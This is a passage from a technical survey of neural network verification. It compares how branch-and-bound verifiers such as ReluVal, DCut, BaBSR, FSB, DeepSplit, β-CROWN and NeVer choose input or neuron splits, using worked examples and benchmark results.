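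Bunel and colleagues classify ReluVal as branch and bound, so it refines locally, as lazy abstraction does. But it doesn't use spurious counterexamples to choose the cut. It looks for a real violation at the region's midpoint, which is convenient but unrelated to the point where the relaxation violated the property.

### Boxes and a diagonal

The network for max(x, y) shows what these predicates can't express. Take a box that ends at the corner (1, 1), with x between 1 − s and 1 and y between 1 − t and 1. Then y − x lies between −t and s, so the second neuron is unstable however small the box is. Putting l = −t and u = s into the triangle relaxation gives

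a ≤ s(y − x + t)/(s + t)

and the output x + a is therefore at most

(tx + sy + st)/(s + t)

This expression grows with both x and y, so its maximum is at the corner, where it equals

1 + st/(s + t)

The bound on the unit square is 1.5, as before. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Any finite set of boxes that covers the square includes one that contains (1, 1), and the bound on that box is above 1 as long as its sides have positive length. So no finite number of axis-parallel cuts can complete the proof, although a single phase split does. Hjort and Rezine designed the example to show this.

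In every such box, the real neuron outputs 0 at x = y = 1, but the relaxation allows a = st/(s + t), which violates the property. Halving a side of the box makes this value smaller, but one of the halves still contains (1, 1), and the relaxation still violates the property there.

ReluVal has a shortcut that might avoid splitting here. If the derivative with respect to an input never changes sign over a region, the output is monotonic in that input, and the tool only has to check the two ends of that input's range. In this example, the derivative ranges for x and y are both [0, 1]. Wang and colleagues state the test for derivatives that are always positive or always negative, so it excludes these ranges because they contain zero. Allowing zero would be equally sound, and checking the four corners of the square would then prove the property without any split. However, this works because max(x,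 y) never decreases as either input grows, and most networks are not monotonic in every input.

The difficulty also disappears if the property has a little slack. Suppose we want to prove that the output is at most 1.1. A square box of side s at the corner has a bound of 1 + s/2, so s must be at most 0.2, and repeated halving first gets below that at s = 1/8. With rectangles, we can stop splitting slightly earlier. If we halve x and y in turn and use the triangle's bound, six splits are enough, and the smallest of the seven resulting boxes measure 1/8 by 1/4.

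Wang and colleagues prove in general that if a verifier cuts every input's range into N equal pieces, the computed output range is at most 2Lw/N wider than the true one. Here w is the width of the input region, and L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the computed output range can grow with the width of the region. Given enough time, input splitting can therefore prove any property that holds with a positive margin. It may never prove one that holds with equality, as the corner shows, but phase splitting can.

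### DCut: cutting along a neuron's bound

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, can cut along such a diagonal. It selects an unstable neuron and takes the two linear expressions that bound its pre-activation from below and above. These divide the input region into up to three parts:

- where the lower expression is at least 0, the neuron must be active;
- where the upper expression is at most 0, the neuron must be inactive;
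- where the lower expression is at most 0 and the upper one at least 0, the phase remains open.

DCut uses a linear-program solver to find and discard empty parts. For a neuron in the first layer, the two expressions are identical, so the third part shrinks to the boundary between the other two. Deeper in the network, the expressions usually differ, and the third part can be a band of inputs where the cut settles nothing about the chosen neuron. This helps explain why the procedure may not terminate.

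The bound propagation needs a box, and the half of the unit square where y ≥ x is a triangle. DCut therefore changes the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut. In the two-neuron network the new coordinates are

x′ = (y − x)/√2 and y′ = (x + y)/√2

and the active part has x′ between 0 and √2/2 and y′ between 0 and √2. DCut finds these ranges with linear programs that involve only the inputs and the cuts so far, which keeps them much smaller than a linear program for the whole network. In practice it adds the change of coordinates to the network as an extra linear layer at the front.

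The second neuron is active throughout the new box, but the box is larger than the triangle it encloses. For example, it includes the point x = 0.5, y = 1.5, which lies outside the original square. The output on this box is y, so the bound is still 1.5 and the proof fails again. DCut then repeats the analysis in the original coordinates with the second neuron fixed as active. The output is again y, but y now ranges over [0, 1], so the proof succeeds. The inactive part works the same way.

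DCut passes the tightest known bounds down to each new subproblem, even if it computed them in other coordinates. The cut supplies the predicate, and the inherited bounds preserve the consequence that matters for this proof, which is the neuron's phase.

### Fewer subproblems, but more time

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose 45 neural networks are a standard verification benchmark. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe the encounter, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A typical problem pairs one network with one property, which specifies a range for each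 input and a condition on the scores.

DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of these problems. In one case it closed 64 subproblems where ReluVal closed 33,000, and in another it closed 17,532 where ReluVal closed 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the problems, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs it solves for each cut. Many of the problems were also too easy for better cuts to save much time. DCut finished about nine out of ten within 10 seconds, taking 0.69 seconds on average.

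Some of the reduction may come from DCut's tighter relaxation rather than its cuts. Hjort and Rezine built DCut on ReluVal's code but took the relaxation from Neurify, ReluVal's successor. A tighter relaxation closes subproblems sooner whatever the shape of the cuts. The cuts also did not improve every measure, since the average depth of the closed subproblems was lower than ReluVal's in only 45.82% of the problems.

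Still, the result shows that a better predicate can take more time than it saves. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) reports an even more extreme case for bounds. Its verifier, part of the CORA toolbox, has to find the ranges of the inputs that satisfy a set of linear constraints, much as DCut does after a cut. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, the verifier averaged 277.0 subproblems and 823 seconds with exact ranges from linear programs, compared with 277.6 subproblems and 1.0 second with a quick approximation.

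The number of subproblems alone is therefore a poor measure of a refinement. In BLAST, running a theorem prover on a failed path is worth the time because one good predicate may close a whole subtree and even stop an endless search. An input splitter that analyzes a box in a fraction of a millisecond can quickly halve the box and try again instead of looking for a better cut.

### Why the number of inputs matters

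Halving input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and within 4 hours it proved an ACAS Xu property that Reluplex had not settled after more than 5 days. Bunel and colleagues report a similar advantage for their input-splitting method, BaBSB, which estimates the bound that halving each input would give and splits the input with the best estimate. BaBSB solved 98.40% of the ACAS Xu problems within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% within two. Reluplex used a slower linear-program solver, so splitting does not explain the whole difference.

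Bunel and colleagues give two reasons why input splits work well. Halving an input's range always leaves two non-empty regions, whereas fixing a phase can create a subproblem that no input satisfies, which the verifier has to detect. Smaller input ranges also tighten the bounds at every layer, while a phase split may barely tighten those in layers before the chosen neuron.

These advantages shrink as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a first-layer neuron weights all its inputs equally, and the inputs all vary by the same amount. With five inputs, halving the range of one narrows the neuron's range by 10%, and halving all five narrows it by 50% but produces 32 boxes. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's range by about 0.06%. Ten levels of halving produce 1,024 boxes and narrow the neuron's range by about 0.6%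 in each. Narrowing it by half would take 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. A single phase split on the same neuron removes the need to relax it, however many pixels feed into it.

Wang, Pei and colleagues, who developed ReluVal, ran into this problem and switched to phase splits in Neurify. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ReluVal always timed out on MNIST networks when each pixel could change by 5 or more. To separate the effects of the relaxation and the splits, they gave ReluVal Neurify's relaxation and ran it on 100 images for each of three networks, with a limit of 600 seconds. The new relaxation let ReluVal settle 15% more cases on average. Neurify, with the same relaxation and phase splits, settled up to 65% more on top of that. Neurify also solves linear programs after each split, so part of this gain may be due to the solver.

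Neurify was also faster on ACAS Xu, by a factor of about 20 on average. A verifier that halves input ranges can therefore be slower even when the network has few inputs. Neurify changed both the relaxation and the splits, so this comparison can't show which kind of split works better for five inputs.

How well input splitting works depends on how many directions the region extends in, which can be far fewer than the number of pixels. A change in brightness moves all the pixels of an image together, so a single number describes it. Neurify checks brightness properties by halving the ranges of all the pixels at once, and the two resulting pieces cover the whole region. It verified such properties this way for a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and more than 10,000 ReLUs.

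For ordinary image properties, where every pixel can vary separately, researchers have mostly moved to phase splits. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) notes that a verifier could use either kind of split at each step, but that phase splits are more effective on large networks. Zhang and colleagues describe the same shift and call the growth of input splitting "intractable" for image classification.

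### Choosing between the two kinds of split

Some verifiers choose at each step whether to split an input or a neuron. Koller and colleagues score input dimensions and unstable neurons on the same scale by estimating how much each contributes to the size of the computed output set. For an input, the score is the width of its range times the rate at which the output set grows with that width. For a neuron, the width of the relaxation's error replaces the width of the input range. The verifier splits the highest-scoring candidate, either at the middle of an input's range or at 0 for a neuron's pre-activation.

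On ACAS Xu, this rule needed 620 subproblems on average, compared with 8,581 for a rule based on the network's gradient at the center of the region. Both rules could split on inputs or neurons, so the test supports the score but doesn't show whether mixing the two kinds of split helps. The verifier matched the best result on four of eight benchmarks from the 2024 international competition for network verifiers.

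Koller and colleagues also narrow the input region without splitting it. Their bounds express the output in terms of the inputs plus an error term, so the method can work out which inputs could still violate the property and discard the rest. For example, it can prove that the output of the two-neuron network is at most 1.1. On the unit square the output is at most (x + y + 1)/2, so a violation needs x + y > 1.2. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be above 0.2. The region shrinks to a square with side 0.8, and repeating the reasoning reduces the side to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.2, where the bound is 1.1 and the proof is complete. This proof needs no splits, whereas halving took six. If the property is that the output is at most 1, however, the first step gives only x + y > 1, which rules out no part of either input's range, so the region does not shrink.

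The new condition on the inputs comes from the property that failed, so it resembles BLAST's predicates more than ReluVal's midpoints do. It also leaves only one region to verify, because the discarded part is already safe. On ACAS Xu, it reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. The extra work saved time on harder problems, and the longest time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. On a benchmark of convolutional networks for scheduling maintenance, where each subproblem takes much more computation to analyze, the average time fell from 8.6 to 0.1 seconds.

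## Choosing splits by estimated gain: BaBSR, FSB and β-CROWN

A verifier that uses phase splits may have thousands of unstable neurons to choose from, and it has to choose again in every subproblem it cannot resolve. Bunel and colleagues' framework, first published in 2018, separates this choice from the rest of branch and bound. A branching rule determines how to split a subproblem, a search strategy determines which subproblem to take next, and a bounding method computes the bounds. Researchers can replace any one of these and keep the other two.

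The framework also makes it easy to compare how older verifiers choose neurons to split. Planet has no rule for ranking them, and Neurify ranks them by gradients. Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every neuron, even where a neuron's output isn't the ReLU of its input, and repairs these mismatches one at a time. If it repairs the same neuron too often, it splits on that neuron. This is fairly close to CEGAR, because it splits where candidate counterexamples keep failing.

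Bunel and colleagues proposed BaBSR for large networks. It estimates how much each possible split would raise the lower bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate, whether or not that neuron contributed to the failed proof. Most of the later rules described here were designed to estimate the same gain more accurately.

### The BaBSR score

The verifier needs a lower bound on a single number, the margin, which must not be negative if the property holds. Take an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, and let b be the constant term in its pre-activation. Let g be the amount by which the margin falls for each unit added to the neuron's output. BaBSR estimates g for every neuron in one backward pass from the output, treating each unstable ReLU on the way as multiplication by r = u/(u − l). The neuron's score is

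|min(r·g·b, (r − 1)·g·b) − (ul/(u − l))·max(g, 0)|

The last term measures the slack in the relaxation. The gap between the slanted side of the triangle and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). If g is positive, the relaxation can lower the margin by up to g times this gap, and a split removes that error. If g is negative, extra output only raises the margin, so the term is zero.

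The term with the minimum accounts for the constant b. The estimate multiplies b by r before the split, and afterwards by 0 in the inactive child and 1 in the active child. The margin therefore changes by r·g·b in the inactive child and (r − 1)·g·b in the active one, and BaBSR uses the smaller change. For example, if l = −1, u = 1, b = 0.5 and g = 1, the slack term is 0.5 and the constant adds 0.25 in the inactive child and −0.25 in the active child. The estimated gains are 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.25.

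A split also changes the weights that the backward pass computes for all earlier layers, but the score leaves out this effect. Including it would take up to two more backward passes per neuron, whereas the simplified score takes only one pass for all neurons.

A small example shows how the score can go wrong. Take the two-neuron network for max(x, y) and add a third input, v, which ranges over [−1, 1]:

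output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) + 2·ReLU(v)

The inputs x and y still range over [0, 1], so the output never exceeds 3, which is the property to prove. The margin is 3 minus the output. The two unstable neurons, the ones for y − x and v, both have bounds of −1 and 1 and no constant term, so both have a slack of 0.5. But g is 1 for y − x and 2 for v, which gives scores of 0.5 and 1. BaBSR therefore splits on v.

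Splitting on v first is the worse choice. The relaxation bounds the output by 3.5, which it reaches at x = y = v = 1. At that point the neuron for v outputs 1, as the real neuron would. All the error comes from the neuron for y − x, which outputs 0.5 where the real one outputs 0. After a split on v, the inactive half has a bound of 1.5 and is finished, but the active half still contains the same abstract counterexample, so its bound is still 3.5. The proof then needs a second split, on y − x, and has three leaves. Splitting on y − x first gives a bound of 3 in both halves, so the proof has only two leaves.

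The score doesn't account for this because it uses the largest error a neuron could have, which occurs at z = 0, rather than the neuron's error at the point where the proof failed.

In practice the score works well on many problems. Bunel and colleagues tested it on networks for MNIST digits against MIPplanet, which gives the exact phase encoding to a commercial integer-programming solver. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR clearly did better. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, it was ahead on easier properties but slightly behind on the hardest. They suggest that the estimates become unreliable after many splits, and that the search has time to make that many on the smaller network because its linear programs solve quickly.

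The score also did badly on synthetic networks whose neurons were strongly correlated within each layer. Fixing one neuron's phase can nearly fix the phases of its neighbours, but the score is computed as if their bounds stayed the same. In the earlier example with two identical copies of a neuron, each of weight one half, the score for either copy is 0.25, but the actual gain is 0.5 if the verifier infers both phases from one split.

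### Strong branching and FSB

A verifier could try every split and compute both children's bounds instead of estimating the gain from a formula. Integer programming has long had such a rule, called full strong branching. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) treats BaBSR's score as a rough approximation of it. In the example above, strong branching would compare the worse child's output bound for each neuron, which is 3.5 for v and 3 for y − x, and split on y − x.

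The difficulty is the cost. One of the networks in their tests has 3,172 ReLUs, so a single choice could take up to 6,344 bound computations. Their rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), tries only a few candidates:

1. Score every unstable neuron with a variant of the BaBSR formula, and separately with the slack term alone.
2. In each layer, keep the neuron with the highest value of each score.
3. Compute quick lower bounds for both children of every neuron on this shortlist.
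4. Split on the neuron whose worse child has the highest bound.

The network with 3,172 ReLUs has three ReLU layers, so the shortlist has at most six neurons and step 3 needs at most twelve bounds. The bounds come from bound propagation, which is much faster than the method the verifier uses to decide whether a subproblem is finished.

Steps 3 and 4 use the worse child because both children need proofs. De Palma and colleagues give the same reason for replacing a maximum with a minimum in the step 1 formula to favour splits that help both children. However, the printed formula seems to do the opposite. With the numbers used earlier (l = −1, u = 1, b = 0.5, g = 1), it gives 0.75, the larger of the two estimated gains, while BaBSR's score is the smaller one. Since step 4 compares actual bounds for both children, the discrepancy affects only which neurons reach the shortlist.

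The shortlist can still leave out the best neuron. In the example with v, both unstable neurons are in the same layer and v is higher on both scores, so FSB would shortlist only v and make the same mistake as BaBSR.

De Palma and colleagues compared the rules on three networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images, using the same bounding method for every rule. They tested 100 properties per network, with a limit of one hour for each property. If the verifier didn't finish in that time, they counted its running time as one hour. The table also includes Lu and Kumar's learned rule, described below.

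| Rule | Base network: subproblems, seconds | Wide network: subproblems, seconds | Deep network: subproblems, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR score | 146,700; 823 | 67,496; 524 | 15,443; 234 |
| Changed formula only | 125,989; 704 | 38,477; 300 | 13,573; 256 |
| Lu and Kumar | 92,904; 634 | 25,337; 275 | 3,959; 88 |
| FSB | 85,434; 546 | 20,324; 247 | 1,702; 32 |

FSB needed the fewest subproblems and the least time on all three, with the largest advantage on the deep network, where it was about seven times faster than splitting by BaBSR's score. Computing real bounds for a few candidates therefore seems worth the small amount of extra computation. The changed formula on its own reduced the number of subproblems on the deep network but took longer. It tended to split neurons in earlier layers, so the verifier had to recompute the bounds of more neurons.

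### Effects on later neurons

Splitting a neuron also tightens the bounds of neurons in later layers, which tightens their relaxations. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT*, call this the indirect effect and add it to the score. Their bounding method records an error for each unstable neuron, equal to the largest vertical distance between the lines that bound its ReLU. It then tracks how much of that error reaches every later neuron and the output. A neuron's direct score is its error at the output. For the indirect score, the method estimates what fraction of each later neuron's error the split would remove, multiplies that fraction by the later neuron's total score, and adds up the results.

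The earlier network for the largest of three inputs has a neuron for y − x that feeds into one for w − m, where m is the larger of x and y. The inputs x and w range over [0, 1] and y ranges over [0, 2]. If parallel lines bound each ReLU, the direct scores are 0.47 for y − x and 0.7 for w − m, the same as their BaBSR scores. The relaxation gives w − m a lower bound of −7/3. The error of the neuron for y − x contributes −2/3 to this bound, or 2/7 of it, so splitting on y − x should remove about 2/7 of the later neuron's error. This adds 2/7 × 0.7 = 0.2 to the score for y − x, raising it to 0.67, nearly level with the 0.7 for w − m.

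This is more accurate, because the two splits are equally good. Either one lowers the output bound in the worse child from 2.63 to 2.33 and leads to a proof with three leaves. The direct score alone makes w − m look much better.

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared DeepSplit with and without the indirect effect in its score on an MNIST network with two hidden layers. Both versions solved the same 75 cases. With the full score, DeepSplit explored an average of 8,643 branches and took 31.6 seconds, compared with 174,040 branches and 429.9 seconds with the direct score alone. DeepSplit also uses gradient descent to look for a real violation near each abstract counterexample, but it doesn't use the counterexample to score neurons.

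### Learned choosers

Lu and Kumar train a model to imitate strong branching, so that the verifier runs this computationally intensive rule only to generate training data. Their model is a graph neural network, which computes with numbers attached to the nodes and edges of a graph. Here the graph is the network under verification, with a node for each input, ReLU and output, and an edge for each weight.

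Every node has features such as its current bounds, its constant term and its value in the solution of the relaxed linear program. The model passes information forward and then backward through the layers several times, then scores every candidate. The same learned parameters apply at every layer, so a model trained on small networks and easy properties also works on larger networks and harder properties. Lu and Kumar report that the model reduces both the number of branches and the time by about 50% compared with the best hand-designed rule then available. If a choice turns out badly, the verifier can fall back on the BaBSR score, and it can also adjust the model during the search.

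FSB, which needs no training, did better than this model in De Palma and colleagues' comparison. They had retrained the model for their own bounding method but left out the adjustment during the search, which Lu and Kumar had found made only a modest difference. A good approximation of strong branching may therefore be easier to compute than to learn, at least for these networks. *Learning to Split*, from December 2025, uses reinforcement learning, in which the chooser also learns from the results of its own splits.

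### Enforcing a phase condition with β-CROWN

Choosing a good neuron to split helps only if the bounding method can use the resulting phase condition. A linear program can include the condition as another constraint, but it is slow to solve. Bound propagation is fast but has no direct way to impose a condition on a neuron in the middle of the network. De Palma and colleagues compared the two methods on the Base network, using BaBSR's score to choose splits. With exact linear programs, the verifier averaged 7,014 subproblems and timed out on 25% of properties. With plain bound propagation, it averaged 725,628 subproblems and timed out on 66%.

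Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to add the condition to bound propagation. Their method builds on CROWN, which bounds each unstable ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the slanted side of the triangle. The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function, whose minimum over a box of inputs is easy to find because each input takes the value at one end of its range.

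Plain CROWN sets the slope α to 0 or 1 depending on whether −l or u is larger. A later version by Xu and colleagues, often called α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every setting gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time.

β-CROWN adds a second kind of adjustable number, a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. For a subproblem that requires z ≥ 0, the key inequality is

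min of f over C with z ≥ 0  ≥  max over β ≥ 0 of (min of f − βz over C)

Here f is the margin and C is the input region. Wherever the condition holds, −βz is at most zero, so f − βz is at most f, and its minimum over all of C is a valid lower bound. For the inactive phase, where z ≤ 0, the method adds βz instead.

The earlier proof that the two-neuron network's output is at least x needs exactly this. In the active child the verifier has to show that y − x is not negative, but its minimum over the whole square is −1. With the multiplier, the verifier minimizes

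(y − x) − β(y − x) = (1 − β)(y − x)

At β = 0 the minimum is still −1. It rises to −0.5 at β = 0.5 and to 0 at β = 1, which completes the proof. Increasing β further makes the bound worse again, and at β = 2 it is back to −1.

The method also works for neurons deeper in the network, whose conditions may not be linear in the inputs. Take the network for the largest of three inputs again, with all inputs now in [0, 1], and consider the child in which the last neuron is inactive. Its condition is w ≤ m, where m = x + a and a is the output of the neuron for y − x. The network's output in this child is m. Suppose we want to show that twice the output is at least w + x, which is true because m is at least as large as both. The margin is 2m − w − x, or x + 2a − w. Without a multiplier, the lower line for a gives a minimum of −1 for every α between 0 and 0.5, and a lower one for steeper slopes. Adding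 β(w − x − a) with β = 1 gives

x + 2a − w + (w − x − a) = a

The lower line then gives a ≥ α(y − x), so the lower bound on a is 0 with α = 0 but −1 with α = 1. Both α and the multiplier therefore need suitable values. With them, the multiplier turns even this condition into a useful linear bound without a linear-program solver.

For several splits the backward pass collects all the multipliers into one expression:

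max over β ≥ 0 of the min over x in C of (k + Kβ)·x + q·β + c

Here β and x are lists of numbers, and the pass computes k, K, q and c from the network's weights, the neuron bounds and the slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, this bound equals the optimum of the linear program with the same neuron bounds. The bound can be better still, because β-CROWN can also use the multipliers to tighten the neuron bounds, which the linear program takes as fixed.

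The multipliers also let the verifier detect subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose a split requires z ≥ 0 but z never exceeds −1 in the region. Then −βz is at least β, so the bound rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the subproblem. CROWN without multipliers cannot detect all such cases, so it needs a linear-program solver to make branch and bound complete.

β-CROWN and a linear-program solver have both been run on the same three CIFAR-10 networks with BaBSR choosing the splits. On the Base network, β-CROWN reduced the average time from 2,368 seconds to 226, while the average number of branches rose from 1,021 to 509,609. The linear-program version ran out of time on 36% of these properties, so its branch count is low partly because some searches never finished. On the deep network, the average time fell from 2,751 seconds to 6. The older figures come from other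 papers, and β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor, so only part of the difference comes from the method.

### A tighter relaxation instead of another split

A verifier can also respond to a failed bound by keeping the subproblem whole and tightening its relaxation. The triangle relaxes each neuron separately and so loses the connections between neurons. For example, let x and y range over [−1, 1] and take

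output = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y)

The true maximum is 2. Each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, and the two triangles together bound the output by x + 2, which reaches 3. Phase splits can prove the bound of 2, but they need two splits and three leaves. A single constraint on both neurons together,

a₁ + a₂ ≤ x + 1,

also proves it, with no split at all. The constraint holds because the left side is a convex function of the inputs and doesn't exceed the right side at any corner of the square.

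MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, uses constraints on groups of neurons inside a branch-and-bound search. Each subproblem takes longer to bound, but the search should need fewer subproblems. These constraints refine the abstraction of a subproblem without splitting it.

Wang and colleagues collected results that show this trade-off for another relaxation tighter than the triangle. On the Base network, again with BaBSR choosing the splits, a verifier using the triangle averaged 195,480 subproblems and 808 seconds. One using the tighter relaxation averaged 12,005 subproblems and 382 seconds, so it took longer on each subproblem but finished in less than half the time. β-CROWN needed the most subproblems of the three but took the least time, because it handles each one very quickly.

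Tighter relaxations without splits don't seem to be enough. PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons together, proved robustness for 59.8% of 1,000 images on a small convolutional network for MNIST, at an average of 42 seconds per image. β-CROWN with FSB proved it for 72.7%, at an average of 7 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, however, both proved 24.8%, the most any method could prove, because attacks had found violations for the remaining images.

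### Which subproblem comes next

BLAST uses a spurious path to determine both where to refine (the pivot) and what predicate to add. In branch and bound, the search strategy determines which subproblem to refine, and a separate branching rule determines which neuron to split.

BaBSR picks the subproblem with the lowest bound, since it seems the most likely to contain a real violation. De Palma and colleagues pick a batch of subproblems with the lowest bounds and split them all at once. Oliva, a 2025 tool, changes only how the next subproblem is chosen.

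Changing the order in which subproblems are visited saves little when the property is true, but a better branching rule can make the tree smaller, which helps whether the property is true or false. The visiting order and the choice of splits can affect each other if the rule learns during the search, as Lu and Kumar's model can, because the subproblems it has already seen influence its later choices.

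### Comparison with CEGAR's choice

CEGAR's refinement always eliminates the counterexample that caused it. The table compares this with the branching rules.

| Rule | Information it uses | Work for each choice | Does the current counterexample disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGAR | The step at which the replay fails | One replay and a heuristic split of one state | Always |
| Strong branching | Both children's bounds for every unstable neuron | Two bounds per unstable neuron | Yes, if both bounds rise |
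| BaBSR | Neuron bounds, weights and constants | One backward pass | No guarantee |
| FSB | The same, plus quick bounds for a shortlist | One backward pass and up to four bounds per layer | No guarantee |
| DeepSplit | Each neuron's error and its effect on later neurons | Sums over pairs of neurons | No guarantee |
| Lu and Kumar | Bounds, weights and the linear program's solution | One run of the graph network | No guarantee |

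The entry for strong branching assumes that the verifier solves each linear program exactly, so the abstract counterexample is the point that minimizes the margin in the parent. If a child also contained this point, that child's bound could be no higher than the parent's. So if both bounds rise, neither child contains the point, and the split must have been on a neuron with a gap between its relaxed and real outputs. In the example with v, splitting on y − x improves both bounds and removes the point, while splitting on v leaves one child's bound unchanged, and the point remains in that child.

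A rule that measures gain accurately can therefore do what CEGAR does without using the counterexample. It also avoids neurons that have a large gap but no influence on the output. The approximations lose the guarantee because they estimate gain from bounds and weights, which give little information about where in the triangle the counterexample lies. Lu and Kumar's model receives the counterexample's value at each neuron and could learn to recognize gaps, although its design does not require this.

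Fast bounding methods also make the counterexample harder to use. An exact linear program returns a value for every neuron, so a verifier can read off the gaps. De Palma and colleagues usually stop their solver before it reaches the optimum, and β-CROWN reduces the whole network to a linear function of the inputs. Both still give the verifier an input to test for a real violation, but a splitting rule would have to reconstruct the neurons' relaxed values before it could find the ones responsible for the failure.

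## Refining activation functions by counterexample: NeVer and NeVer2

BaBSR, FSB and DeepSplit all choose which neuron to split without using information about where the last proof failed. NeVer, one of the earliest network verifiers, had a counterexample loop eight years before Bunel and colleagues first published their framework. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) describes how NeVer replaces a network's activation functions with coarse approximations and makes them finer whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious.

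### NeVer: covering a sigmoid with boxes

NeVer handles networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons apply the logistic function, a kind of sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This curve rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it has no linear pieces to split on. The property to prove is that the output stays between two thresholds for every input in a box.

The approximation depends on a single number, p. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over any stretch of length p. NeVer cuts the z axis into steps of length p and covers the curve in each step with a box of height p/4, starting from the sigmoid's value at the left end of the step. One long box at each end covers the parts where the curve is within p/4 of 0 or 1. With p = 0.5, for example, an approximated neuron with pre-activation 0 can output anything from 0.5 to 0.625, whereas the real neuron outputs 0.5.

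The tool then runs this loop:

1. Build the approximate network for the current p and pass it to HySAT, a solver for Boolean combinations of arithmetic constraints.
2. If HySAT finds no violation, report that the network is safe.
3. Otherwise take the box of inputs that HySAT returns and run the real network on its midpoint. If the output is outside the thresholds, report a real violation.
4. If not, divide p by a fixed rate and start again.

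The same p applies to every neuron and to every part of each sigmoid, so step 4 refines the whole network at once. The new abstraction would be the same whichever spurious counterexample HySAT had found. Pulina and Tacchella write that refinement is "not guided by the counterexample, but just caused by it", and call the method counterexample-triggered instead of counterexample-guided.

As a result, a refinement may leave the counterexample in place, unlike in CEGAR, where every refinement removes it. Suppose a counterexample depends on a neuron outputting 0.6 at z = 0. Pulina and Tacchella started with p = 0.5 and divided it by 1.1 each time, which lowers the top of the box at z = 0 from 0.625 to 0.614, then 0.603, then 0.594. Only the third refinement brings the top below 0.6 and so removes the counterexample.

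They tested NeVer on a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples had positions within 0.35 meters of the center, so they checked whether the predictions would stay in that range too. NeVer found real violations of the ±0.35 meter threshold, and of wider thresholds at ±0.45 and ±0.55 meters. It proved the network safe for ±0.575 meters in 11 rounds and about 6 seconds, by which time p had fallen to about 0.19. According to a 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, this network is tiny by later standards, and a designer who only needs the output to stay in a range could clamp it.

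Refining everywhere is also slow. With thresholds of ±0.65 meters, p = 0.5 is fine enough for a proof, which took HySAT 0.13 seconds. The same proof took 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005, because smaller steps mean more boxes and a larger formula. Pulina and Tacchella concluded that one should start with a coarse approximation and refine it as needed. These times are also a reason to refine only where needed, since narrowing the boxes just around the counterexample's pre-activations would add far less to the formula.

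The spurious counterexamples contained useful information about where the network was weak, but NeVer's refinement did not use it. Pulina and Tacchella took one from the ±0.575 check, computed the arm's true position for that input with a simulator, and retrained the network with this extra example. NeVer could then prove thresholds of ±0.4 meters. For ten other networks, each retrained with a random extra example, the tightest provable thresholds ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6 meters.

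### NeVer2: a refinement level for each neuron

In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) tried to use more of the counterexample in NeVer2, a successor to NeVer that verifies ReLU networks. NeVer2 pushes sets of values through the network one layer at a time. It stores them as star sets, each with a center, a list of directions and linear constraints on how far a point can move along each direction.

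Every neuron has a whole-number refinement level. At level 0, NeVer2 replaces an unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation and adds one variable for the neuron's output to the star set. At any higher level, it splits on the neuron's phase instead. The levels therefore control refinement as p does in NeVer, but separately for each neuron.

A neuron's level applies to every set that reaches it. In the earlier network that computes the largest of three inputs, the proof needs only three sets, but raising both unstable neurons to level 1 produces four because it also splits the half that needs no further splitting. Lazy abstraction was designed to avoid this kind of global refinement.

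In *pyNeVer* (2021), Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella had already tried a simple rule for setting the levels, which they called mixed analysis. It raises the level of at most one neuron in each layer. In the version that Demarchi and Guidotti used for comparison, this is the neuron whose triangle has the largest area, −lu/2 for bounds l and u. NeVer2 works forward through the layers, so it compares areas in each layer after applying the refinements in earlier layers.

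The counterexample-guided method works as follows:

1. Set every level to 0 and compute the network's possible outputs. If none of them violates the property, report that it holds.
2. Pick a random point from the outputs that violate the property.
3. Look for an input on which the real network gives nearly this output. Starting from some input, draw a cloud of random points around it, keep the one whose output is closest to the target, and repeat from there.
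4. If the result is a real violation, report it.
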